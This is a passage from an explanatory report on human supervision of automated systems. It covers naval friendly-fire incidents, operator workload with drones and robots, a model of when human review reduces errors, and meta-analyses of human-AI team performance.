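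The airliner was in the air for seven minutes, and the captain had less than five to decide. He and his crew were already fighting Iranian gunboats, watching over a helicopter that had come under fire and tracking an Iranian patrol aircraft. The captain was also directing two other American warships. One of the ship's guns had failed, and at one point the ship leaned sharply as it turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun on its targets.

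Soon after the airliner took off, an operator detected an IFF code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code, and Crowe thought it might have come from another aircraft. The operator had set the equipment to question aircraft around the airport, which military aircraft also used. The equipment did not follow the airliner automatically, so he had to keep adjusting the range by hand.

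When the airliner was less than 15 miles away, another crew member reported that it was descending, as if to attack. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The first mistaken report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to shoot. The main display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Crowe noted that the officers had to keep shifting their attention between displays to get vital information. He recommended correcting both problems.

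Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role. He thought crew members may have fitted later readings to the attack they expected after hearing that the aircraft was an F-14. This is consistent with narrowed attention, but their expectation alone could also explain it.

Crowe doubted that the mistakes had decided the outcome. The aircraft came from an airfield that the military used, flew towards the ship during a battle and did not answer repeated warnings. An attacker could also have used a civilian air corridor as a disguise. The captain of USS Sides, one of the two ships under the Vincennes captain's direction, later wrote that he had followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat, which suggests that a different judgement was possible. However, unlike the Vincennes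 captain, he was not fighting gunboats, and he wrote after learning what the aircraft was.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy planned to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. No one faced disciplinary action.

### USS Gettysburg

The crew of another Aegis cruiser made a similar mistake 36 years later, when equipment that should have identified friendly aircraft was not working properly. Early on 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet.

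The inquiry found faults in the ship's IFF equipment and Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF system was down. Their radar coverage had also been reduced until shortly before the shots so that a helicopter could land. Link 16 had been down for about three hours earlier that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

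The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jets therefore appeared as "unknown" on the ship's screens. The crew thought the IFF was working, so the lack of a reply seemed to be evidence of an enemy, although with the IFF broken it meant almost nothing. The inquiry found that this false belief and distractions among the sailors on watch were part of the cause.

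The cruiser Gettysburg had little recent practice working with the carrier, having spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its group. After a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and the cruiser crew's failure to challenge mistakes forcefully (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025).

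The investigators wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the crew's understanding of events, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). Business Insider reports that fatigue may also have contributed. These findings are tentative, and much of the published inquiry is blacked out. The public accounts do not show that the investigators blamed cognitive overload or too much automation.

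The two naval inquiries reached very different verdicts. Crowe thought the Vincennes captain had acted reasonably with little time and conflicting evidence. The later investigators found that sailors across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire was not prudent. The crews may have differed less than the verdicts did, because the inquiries used different standards. Crowe judged the Vincennes captain by what was in his mind at the time, while the later inquiry judged the Gettysburg captain by all the information available to him. A captain with poor situation awareness can meet Crowe's standard but fail the later one.

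The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain about a month later. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that affected other ships, and has introduced 15 training measures.

### The attack in Kuwait

The deadliest attack on American troops in the war with Iran adds little evidence about operators' workload, because operators reportedly received no warning that they could have overlooked. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army has not published its report, but journalists obtained a redacted copy in December. According to KTBB's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack* (2026), the report found that no radar or other defence had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded.

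The report runs to nearly 400 pages, but much of it is blacked out. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) says that soldiers heard the "all clear" about 20 minutes before the drone struck. That message may have rested on someone's judgement, but the published accounts do not show who made it or how busy they were. The soldiers' statements point to a lack of equipment. The Associated Press' *US soldiers' accounts contradict Army's finding that it made 'every effort'* reports that several said they had asked for a counter-drone system and that the Army had refused.

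Friendly fire has also continued during the war. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 in December. The American military is still investigating the F-16's loss, and neither case is yet evidence about automation or overload.

### The case for automatic fire

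Relying on people instead of automatic weapons also has risks, because a person can be too slow to stop an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors before the ship had fired a shot. The ship had a gun that could shoot at incoming missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby. The Navy then told its captains more clearly that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and the captain of the Vincennes was following those rules a year later.

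Speed is the strongest reason for automation. A ballistic missile that arrives at 1,500 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in ten seconds. Hawley, despite his criticisms, accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles at once clearly requires a high level of automation. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six shots in that time, and 14 missiles get through even if every decision is correct.

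Trusting the computer too little can be as dangerous as trusting it too much. All nine of Patriot's successful engagements in 2003 were against ballistic missiles, which gave its crews little time to intervene. The Vincennes case shows that a person can introduce an error into accurate data. A computer that displayed "climbing" beside the airliner would have helped the crew without deciding whether to fire.

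Letting the weapon fire automatically at ballistic missiles, but requiring approval for aircraft, protects aircraft only if the computer can tell them from missiles. The Army used Patriot in much this way in 2003. The division makes sense because ballistic missiles carry no crew and leave little time to decide. But the computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile, and the F/A-18 was shot down in response to a missile that did not exist.

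## Soldiers and pilots who direct drones and robots under threat

Soldiers who steer robots and pilots who direct drones often have to keep watch for themselves, whereas an air defence crew usually works inside a van or a ship while other people keep watch outside. The enemy is trying to kill these soldiers and pilots, and they can't see what is happening around them while they look at a screen.

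Soldiers have had this problem with simpler devices. American special forces use a smartphone app called ATAK, which shows maps, messages and the positions of friendly troops. Patton and Rubinstein (2023), in *A Proposed Methodology to Assess Cognitive Overload*, report that a soldier absorbed in the app can lose track of the surroundings and need another soldier as a guide to avoid walking into things. The evidence is anecdotal, and Patton and Rubinstein, who work for the US Army, proposed an experiment to test it.

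A machine can also make its operator safer. A soldier who first sends a robot into a building can learn what is inside before entering. The robot makes the soldier safer overall if it removes more danger than the distraction of operating it adds.

### Watching for threats while managing a convoy

In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) tested whether automating some of an operator's work with robots would help the operator notice threats. Thirty people from the Orlando area each played the commander of a vehicle travelling through a simulated city in convoy with a robot ground vehicle and a drone.

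The participants had to manage the convoy and guard their own vehicle at the same time. To manage the convoy, they stopped and restarted the three vehicles to keep them the right distance apart, and changed the route when a report or an obstacle required it. To guard their vehicle, they watched cameras that covered its whole surroundings and clicked on any armed civilian or armed vehicle. Friendly soldiers and unarmed civilians also appeared. Each mission contained 30 threats, but the researchers counted only those close to the route the participant chose.

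Everyone completed three missions, each designed to last 25 to 40 minutes, with different amounts of help from a software agent called RoboLeader. In the manual condition, RoboLeader gave no help. In the semi-autonomous condition, it kept the vehicles properly spaced. In the fully autonomous condition, it also proposed new routes and carried them out if the participant approved. Despite the condition's name, this rerouting is only level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation.

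| | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats detected | 55% | 65% | 64% |
| False reports of threats, per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 71% | 76% | 77% |
| Reported workload (0 to 100) | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Share of time looking at the map | 37% | 19% | 18% |
| Share of time looking at the vehicle's forward cameras | 34% | 48% | 48% |
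| Share of time looking at the vehicle's rear cameras | 20% | 20% | 21% |

When RoboLeader took over the spacing, participants looked at the map about half as much and detected more threats. They spent most of the time they gained watching the vehicle's forward cameras, and some watching the video from the drone and the robot vehicle. They watched the rear hardly more than before, although some threats were visible only there.

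Help with the routes again reduced the workload operators reported but did not improve detection. The differences in false reports and in answers about the situation were not statistically significant overall.

Even with RoboLeader's help, participants missed more than a third of the threats. Nobody did the guarding task without also managing the robots, so the experiment cannot show how many of these misses came from managing them. The outcome measures also left out how well participants ran the convoy, so a participant who neglected the robots to watch the cameras would have scored well.

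The best amount of help seemed to depend on the person. Before the missions, participants took a test of how well they could work out directions from an imagined position. Those who scored in the lower half detected more threats with each increase in help, while those in the upper half did best when RoboLeader handled only the spacing and got worse when it also planned routes. Wright and colleagues suggest that the more skilled participants became disengaged. This explanation is plausible, but each half contained only 15 people, and the researchers also compared participants by other abilities and by experience with video games. Another experiment would have to confirm the pattern before designers relied on it.

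The participants were also in no danger. Fear sometimes narrows attention in the stress experiments, so it could have made these participants neglect the rear cameras even more.

### Soldiers who steer ground robots

The vehicles in that experiment mostly drove themselves, but many soldiers have to steer a robot by hand. The US Army's small unmanned ground vehicle is a light, tracked robot that can climb stairs. Soldiers use it to search buildings and tunnels and to look for bombs in vehicles and on roads.

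Catrambone, Lipinski and colleagues (2014), in *Soldier Cognitive Processes*, studied what its operators need to know. Three instructors, who had all used such robots in combat, carried out typical tasks while a researcher who was new to the robot asked them to explain each step. The researcher then tried the tasks, which exposed things the instructors had forgotten to mention because they did them automatically. The team identified five kinds of knowledge:

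- how to work the buttons, menus and cameras
- how to combine these actions to get something done, such as climbing stairs
- military knowledge, such as where an enemy might hide a bomb
- general knowledge, such as how many exhaust pipes a truck should have
- how to describe what the robot sees to a leader who cannot see it

The first kind is procedural, and the second is largely tactical. To send the robot downstairs, for example, the operator has to line it up with the top step and choose a camera that can look down, because the driving camera may face only forward. The operator then judges the depth of the steps from a flat picture and moves the robot's neck and flippers to keep it from tipping over. An operator who has to search for the right button has less attention left for these judgements.

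Much of a soldier's existing knowledge is still useful, but applying it through a robot takes effort. A soldier entering a dangerous room knows to check the doorway for a tripwire and then look left and right. Someone on foot can do this by turning their head, but an operator has to turn the robot or its camera and remember which way it is facing.

Only the operator could see the robot's pictures, so they had to talk to a leader while driving the robot. In Wickens's terms, watching the pictures competes with watching the surroundings for focal vision, and listening to the leader's instructions competes with reporting back for verbal resources.

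The Army planned to make running the robot an extra duty for soldiers who already had other jobs, without adding specialist operators. While a soldier searches a building with the robot, the unit has one fewer person to do that soldier's regular job and may need a second soldier to protect the operator.

In *Cognitive Processing Considerations of the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle*, Ingurgio, Catrambone and Wampler (2014) expected operators' workload to rise under fire, but neither paper measured workload or counted errors. Demonstrations of a robot by three experts in and around a training building can show what the job demands, but not how often a frightened beginner would fail at it.

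### How Ukrainian drone crews divide the work

Ukrainian drone crews deal with the same conflict by dividing the work among several people. Many of their attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones. An FPV operator generally steers by hand using live video from the drone, which may appear in goggles, as Dudek (2025) explains in *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit*, a doctoral thesis on directing drones from a fighter. A pilot wearing goggles cannot see an attacker approaching.

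Soldiers and journalists commonly describe crews of three or four. The pilot flies the drone. A navigator follows its position on a map, often with video from a separate reconnaissance drone, and tells the pilot where to turn and what lies ahead. A third person prepares the drones, batteries and explosives, and some crews have a driver. The division of work varies with the drone, the unit and how many people are available.

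Drone crews do not always have a separate guard. They often work from a dugout or basement and depend on concealment, nearby infantry and electronic detectors that warn of enemy drones. A crew member who is not busy can also keep watch. Each side hunts the other's operators, and in 2025 Russia's Rubikon drone units became known for attacking Ukrainian crews and their supply roads.

Giving the pilot a crew protects the pilot's attention but takes more soldiers. A platoon of 30 that provides two crews of four has 22 people left for everything else. The eight crew members also need specialised training, so infantry can't easily replace them. A crew of three flying one drone has a fan-out of only a third of a drone per person.

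Some flights fail despite this effort. Jakub Jajcay, who volunteered in an FPV team in 2024 and 2025, wrote in the magazine *War on the Rocks* that 43 percent of its sorties hit the intended target. But drones can be a better use of soldiers than the alternatives. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

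None of this measures what the navigator adds. A proper test would compare crews with and without a navigator on similar missions, counting both crew casualties and targets hit. The spread of navigators is still some evidence that they are useful, since short-staffed units have a strong reason to drop anyone they do not need.

### What a fighter pilot has to command

The US Air Force plans to have F-22 and F-35 pilots direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), jet-powered drones that can carry weapons, gather information, jam enemy electronics or act as decoys. Both fighters have only one seat, so the pilot has no navigator to handle the drones. The Air Force has ordered two CCA designs into production and wants at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*.

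The pilot gives the drone a task and the drone's software flies it. AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026) describes a February flight in which an F-22 pilot told a drone to carry out manoeuvres, moved the points on its route, and ordered it to patrol and engage simulated threats. In October, another F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, a prototype of one of the two production designs. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the drone's software turned broad commands into manoeuvres, but that the Air Force did not disclose what these were.

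The pilot has to choose which drone to send, give the order, check that the drone has interpreted it correctly, and notice if the situation changes before the drone finishes. Armed drones need closer supervision. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in 2024 that they would have to stay under tight control through a direct line-of-sight radio link. By default, a drone that lost contact would fly home. The pilot may therefore have to think about the link when deciding where to fly.

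Some engineers hope that pilots will find leading drones no harder than leading other pilots' aircraft. In The Drive's *How Fighter Jet Pilots Could Stop Worrying*, Jason Clark of the defence company Raytheon compares the task to that of a flight leader with three human wingmen. Flight leaders show that one pilot can lead several aircraft in combat, but a human wingman can understand a vague instruction, notice that the leader has missed something and speak up. If a drone cannot do these things, the leader has to give more precise orders and check more often.

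### Tablets, helmets and voice commands

Most tests so far have used a touchscreen tablet in the cockpit. It is quick to install because engineers don't have to rewrite the aircraft's own software, but the pilot has to look down to use it. Two fighters flying towards each other at 500 knots each get about 2.5 kilometres closer during a five-second look at a tablet.

Some of the strongest criticism of tablets comes from people at companies working on the drones. TWZ's *F-35 AI-Enabled Drone Controller Capability Successfully Demonstrated* quotes Michael Atwood of General Atomics, which makes one of the two CCA designs. He had flown in a jet with a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone use its weapons, while thinking about another aircraft. Steve Fino of Raytheon, a former F-15 pilot, conceded in 2022 that the tablet was less than ideal because pilots do not want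 another thing to look at. These are personal judgements, but neither man's employer gains much from them.

Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-22 and F-35, is more positive about tablets. It says its tests show that a pilot in either aircraft can use one to direct several drones. But in a test it announced in November 2024, the person giving orders sat in the back seat of a two-seat L-39 jet and directed two other jets that stood in for drones. The test showed that the commands worked, but it couldn't show whether someone could give them while flying a fighter alone.

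A helmet display could let the pilot keep looking outside. In July 2026, BAE Systems showed a prototype called Project Intuity, which projects information onto the visor, tracks the pilot's head movements and plays sounds that seem to come from a particular direction. Military Times reports that the company says the visor has twice the display area of current systems but has given no date for putting the technology into service. A larger display area does not by itself reduce workload, and it leaves room for more symbols.

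Pilots can also look at the scene outside through a display without attending to it. In a NASA simulator study published in 1980, some airline pilots who used a head-up display, which projects flight information as symbols onto a glass screen in front of the pilot, failed to notice another aircraft on the runway where they were about to land. They were attending to the symbols, even though the runway was in the same direction.

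Dudek compared several ways of giving orders in simulator studies with German fighter pilots. The pilots could press buttons on a touchscreen, draw gestures on it, speak, or look at an object and press a physical button. The best method depended heavily on the situation, so Dudek recommends giving pilots a choice. Speech leaves the eyes free, for instance, but a pilot who is already talking on the radio can't use it.

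The same research tested software that flagged problems in the pilot's orders and suggested alternatives. This could help pilots notice the system's errors, but pilots took longer to give orders than with software that only proposed a plan. A pilot under attack may not have the extra time, so the better design depends on how harmful a wrong order is compared with a late one.

Operators also have to learn each method. In trials at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, fighter pilots had about a day and a half of briefing on the cockpit's functions before they flew full missions with up to three drones and a swarm. They were already expert pilots, so most of that time presumably went on the skills the new equipment required.

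### Two drones or eight

The number of drones a fighter pilot will direct is still uncertain, and the published figures are based on very different kinds of evidence. Several of these figures come from the Air & Space Forces Magazine article *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*.

| Who gave the figure | Drones per fighter | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force planners | 2 | Planning assumption |
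| Air Force leaders, including Kendall, from 2022 | 2 to 5 | Suggestions for the programme |
| Mitchell Institute, a think tank, 2022 | 6 or 7 | Policy recommendation |
| Lockheed Martin, 2024 and 2025 | Up to 8 | Company's own work, without workload figures |
| F-22 test with a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | 1 | Flight with simulated combat |

Major General Joseph Kunkel, who led the design of the Air Force's future force, said in January 2025 that the workable ratios of drones to pilots were "bigger than we thought". He said that fairly simple software had reduced pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively. Kunkel had access to classified tests and was not selling a product, so his statement deserves more weight than a manufacturer's. But he had a programme to promote, and he gave neither the number of drones nor the workload results.

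The Navy has also had F-35 pilots use a tablet to direct several drones in a simulator, where the pilots fought alongside the drones and hit targets with missiles. Fletcher describes the exercise as a success but gives no figures for workload or for how well the pilots kept track of their own surroundings, so they may still have been close to their limit.

*Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025) measured how well five experienced military helicopter pilots kept track of their drones in a simulator. The pilots assigned tasks to a growing number of drones, up to seven. From time to time, a message told the pilot to look at a particular drone on the map. The researchers used eye tracking to time how long the pilot took to find it, assuming that someone who knows where a drone is will look straight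 at it.

| Drones | Typical (median) time to find the right one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 s |
| 3 | 0.80 s |
| 4 | 0.54 s |
| 6 | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 0.67 s |

When pilots had a poor idea of where a drone was, they often looked first at another drone, especially one they had just used. Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots seemed to lose track of their drones once they had more than two, well below the five to seven the researchers had expected. The figures support this only weakly, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the time with four drones was close to the time with two. Every pilot also began with one drone and gradually received more, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

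The test was easier than combat in one important way, because the pilots did not have to fly, but it was also harder because the drones' tasks did not form a realistic mission that might have helped the pilots remember where each drone was. The study is too small to set a limit at two drones, but it does not support a claim of eight.

The number of drones matters because each one takes time from the same pilot. Suppose every drone needs five seconds of attention a minute. Two drones would leave the pilot 50 seconds for flying and watching for threats, while eight would leave 20. If more capable software cut the five seconds to one, eight drones would take less time than two did before. A ratio of drones to pilots therefore means little unless we also know how much attention each drone needs and how much work the pilot still has to do in the fighter.

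Even good simulator results might not carry over to flight. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) notes that fighter pilots must also cope with acceleration, heat, vibration and the risk of too little oxygen, and that workload findings from controlled tests transfer poorly to operations.

### General Cropsey's warning

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on simulation and training that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. He said cognitive load was already overwhelming operators in general, and that a pilot's decisions in combat would have to become largely intuitive. He made a comparison with a smartphone, which is complicated inside but simple to use.

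Cropsey seems to contradict Kunkel, who had said almost two years earlier that pilots' workload was under control, but they may have been talking about different parts of the job. Kunkel was describing how pilots direct the drones, which simpler commands can make easier, while Cropsey was worried about the information the drones send back. A drone that needs one order every ten minutes may still report radar contacts continuously, and eight drones may report the same aircraft eight times in slightly different places.

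Someone has to combine those reports before the pilot can use them. In 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lockheed Working on Tech to Integrate F-35 with CCAs* listed this among the problems officials still had to solve. Software can merge the eight reports into one symbol, which greatly reduces the pilot's work. But if it merges two aircraft into one symbol, the pilot may never learn that the second exists. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also had a simple display, which showed the wrong symbol.

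Cropsey, a senior official responsible for buying the equipment, did not consider the problem of overload solved, even after successful flights. He gave no measurements, so his warning does not show that pilots who direct drones are overloaded. A flight with a single drone is also weak evidence about overload, because the flood of data he described would come from connecting many sensors.

Pilots may accept a heavier workload if the drones keep them alive. Kendall recalled asking a crew that was developing tactics for the drones why there was not more resistance to them. A young fighter pilot answered that they "are going to save our lives", according to Defense News (2026). He could be right even if the drones distract him. Suppose that, without drones, an enemy fires at a fighter on 10 missions out of 100, and the pilot misses the warning and dies in one attack out of five, which makes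 two deaths. If drones draw away half of the attacks but the distracted pilot misses two warnings out of five, there are still two deaths. The drones save lives only if the pilot misses fewer warnings than that.

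## When a human supervisor improves the result

A supervisor can correct a machine's mistakes, but can also overrule the machine when it was right. Supervision improves the overall result only if the benefit of the corrections outweighs the combined harm from wrong overrides and from taking attention away from the main task.

### A model of joint error

Three rates determine how many errors remain after a person reviews a machine's output:

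- **e** is the share of outputs that the machine gets wrong.
- **d** is the share of those errors that the person catches and corrects.
- **f** is the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides.

joint error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Errors that the machine makes and the person misses occur at rate e(1 − d), and errors that the person adds occur at rate (1 − e)f. The machine alone errs at rate e, so the person reduces errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f.

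Suppose a supervisor corrects 40 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of its correct outputs. The first figure is about the share of silent defects that programmers fixed in the experiment with the coding agent. The table shows the result for machines of different quality.

| Machine's error rate | Machine errors missed, per 1,000 outputs | Errors added by the person, per 1,000 outputs | Joint error rate |
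|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 16 | 13.6% |
| 10% | 60 | 18 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 19 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 12 | 19.6 | 3.16% |
| 1% | 6 | 19.8 | 2.58% |

The supervisor helps a great deal when the machine's error rate is 20 percent, but at 5 percent, supervision reduces errors by only one per 1,000 outputs. At 30 seconds per check, reviewing those outputs takes more than eight hours, and almost any harm to the supervisor's main task during that time would outweigh the benefit. Below an error rate of about 4.8 percent, the results are better without the supervisor.

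When the machine is very accurate, a supervisor makes the results worse, because there are few errors to catch and many correct outputs to wrongly override. Better detection barely helps at that point. If the machine had an error rate of 2 percent, a supervisor who caught every error but overrode 2 percent of the correct outputs would lower the joint error rate only to 1.96 percent.

A supervisor can help more by stepping in only when certain. Such a supervisor might catch 25 percent of the errors and override 0.25 percent of the correct outputs. With the same machine, the joint rate would then be about 1.7 percent. This supervisor misses more of the machine's errors than the one in the table but improves the result because they add so few of their own. More suspicion generally raises both d and f, as lowering the threshold of an alarm does.

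The value of d may change when the machine improves. The figure of 40 percent comes from programmers whose agent was usually wrong at first. A supervisor whose machine errs one time in fifty may catch a smaller share of the errors, although higher stakes could make the supervisor more careful.

### When some errors cost more than others

The formula so far gives all errors equal weight. If a machine error does more harm than a wrong override, the supervisor can be worth having even when the total number of errors rises. At a machine error rate of 2 percent, the supervisor in the table prevents 8 errors per 1,000 outputs and adds 19.6 through wrong overrides. The supervisor therefore reduces the total harm if the average machine error is more than about two and a half times as harmful as a wrong override.

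A rare catastrophe can by itself determine whether a human supervisor improves the result. Suppose software approves or rejects 100,000 payments and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Each of these mistakes costs $10, and so does each wrong override by the supervisor. Once in 100,000 payments, on average, the software also sends $100,000 to a fraudster.

With the supervisor, ordinary errors rise from 2,000 to 3,160, which costs an extra $11,600. But if the supervisor also stops 40 percent of the frauds, that saves an average of $40,000, for a net saving of $28,400. Checking every payment for 30 seconds would take about 833 hours, so the supervisor saves roughly $34 an hour and is worth having only if their time costs less than that.

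This result depends on the supervisor noticing an event they may never have seen. If they stop only 10 percent of the frauds, the average saving falls to $10,000, which is less than the cost of the wrong overrides. The case for a supervisor is therefore much stronger when a catastrophic error looks unusual, like an enormous payment, than when it looks routine. It is also stronger if the supervisor reviews only the few outputs that could do serious damage, because they then have fewer correct outputs to override by mistake.

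High stakes don't always justify having a human supervisor, because a wrong override can be catastrophic too. A ship's crew that stops its air defence weapon from firing at a real missile may lose the ship.

### Experiments with people, AI and both together

Few workplaces know their own values of d and f, but researchers have often compared the performance of people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as in the model.

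The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. The combination of person and system scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

The result depended strongly on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people did, the combination beat both, by an average of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI did, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The model predicts roughly this pattern, since a better machine leaves fewer errors to correct and a less capable person is worse at recognising them.

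Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

When classifying bird pictures, the AI alone made 27 errors per 100 and people working with it made 10, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. When classifying reviews, people working with the AI made 31 errors per 100, four more than the AI alone. If they corrected 40 percent of the AI's errors on the reviews, they must also have overridden about a fifth of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

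The type of task also mattered. A person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27, when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain could have been due to chance, because it came from only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. The types may differ because a person doing creative work can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

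Most of these experiments tested systems that predate current generative AI, so they are out of date as a guide to what AI can do. An update from October 2026 covers only generative AI, and almost none of its studies appeared in the earlier analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers, extract the numbers and combine 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People and AI working together again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

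The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. This is a serious gap, because an experiment that only compares people with and without AI can't show whether people improve on what the AI does alone. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the systems in it are weaker than those of late 2026. If AI has improved faster than people's ability to check it, supervisors may now add even less on such tasks.

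Both analyses set a demanding standard by comparing the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the system. An organisation may not know in advance which that will be, so a hospital that is unsure whether its doctors or its software are more accurate may reasonably use both. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages do not predict what would happen in any particular workplace.

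The most useful finding for designers is that, in the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The earlier analysis included only three experiments with a fixed division of this kind, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. The later finding is a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test it.

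In 2022 Christian Leibig and colleagues used past mammograms from German breast cancer screening to simulate a system in which software decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to radiologists. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. Together they found a share of the cancers 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist alone did, and correctly cleared slightly more of the healthy women. The radiologists had read the images without seeing the software's results, so the simulation could not show whether they would become less careful while working with it.

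### What an error rate leaves out

The model assumes that the machine's error rate is known. In practice, the rate usually comes from tests, and conditions may change. Suppose a machine errs on 2 percent of outputs in tests but 20 percent when an enemy jams its sensors. The supervisor in the first table adds 1.16 errors per 100 outputs in normal conditions and removes 6.4 during jamming. If nobody can tell which conditions apply, the supervisor reduces total errors as long as jamming occurs more than about 15 percent of the time. This assumes that the jamming does not also mislead the supervisor.

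A supervisor may also have information that the machine lacks. A nurse who has just moved a patient can explain an odd reading on the heart monitor, and an officer who knows that friendly jets are returning has a reason to doubt a computer that labels them as missiles. People can also notice that the machine is working toward the wrong goal. A program can do exactly what was requested and still be useless to the customer, in which case the error rate depends on whether an error means departing from the request or failing to meet the customer's needs.

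Information that the machine lacks helps a supervisor improve the result only if it arrives in time. This advantage may shrink as designers connect machines to more sources, and a person who sees only the machine's output does not have it.

Organisations also want someone to answer for the result. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an American military instruction that makes developers fully accountable for code they generate with AI. The instruction has been in effect since September 2026, and it requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Accountability can improve the result by giving developers a reason to check carefully, which raises d.

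Making someone responsible for an error doesn't give them the ability to prevent it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the death in Tempe, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the test operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator had watched television at the wheel and deserved some of the blame. But punishing the operator didn't address the company's decision to have one person monitor the car alone.

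Some decisions may need a person for reasons other than accuracy. Someone who faces prison or the loss of a benefit may want a person to hear their side, explain the decision and have the authority to change it. Many people also think a machine should never decide to kill a person. These concerns are about legitimacy, so they would remain even if the machine performed better.

Having a human decide can make a process more legitimate but less accurate. If a machine wrongly refuses 2 percent of claims and a human decision-maker raises the error rate to 3.16 percent, about 12 more people in every 1,000 get the wrong decision. A society may accept those extra errors in exchange for a fair hearing, but it should know how many there are. If the decision-maker accepts whatever the machine recommends, claimants don't get a fair hearing or a human decision.

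### What European and American rules require

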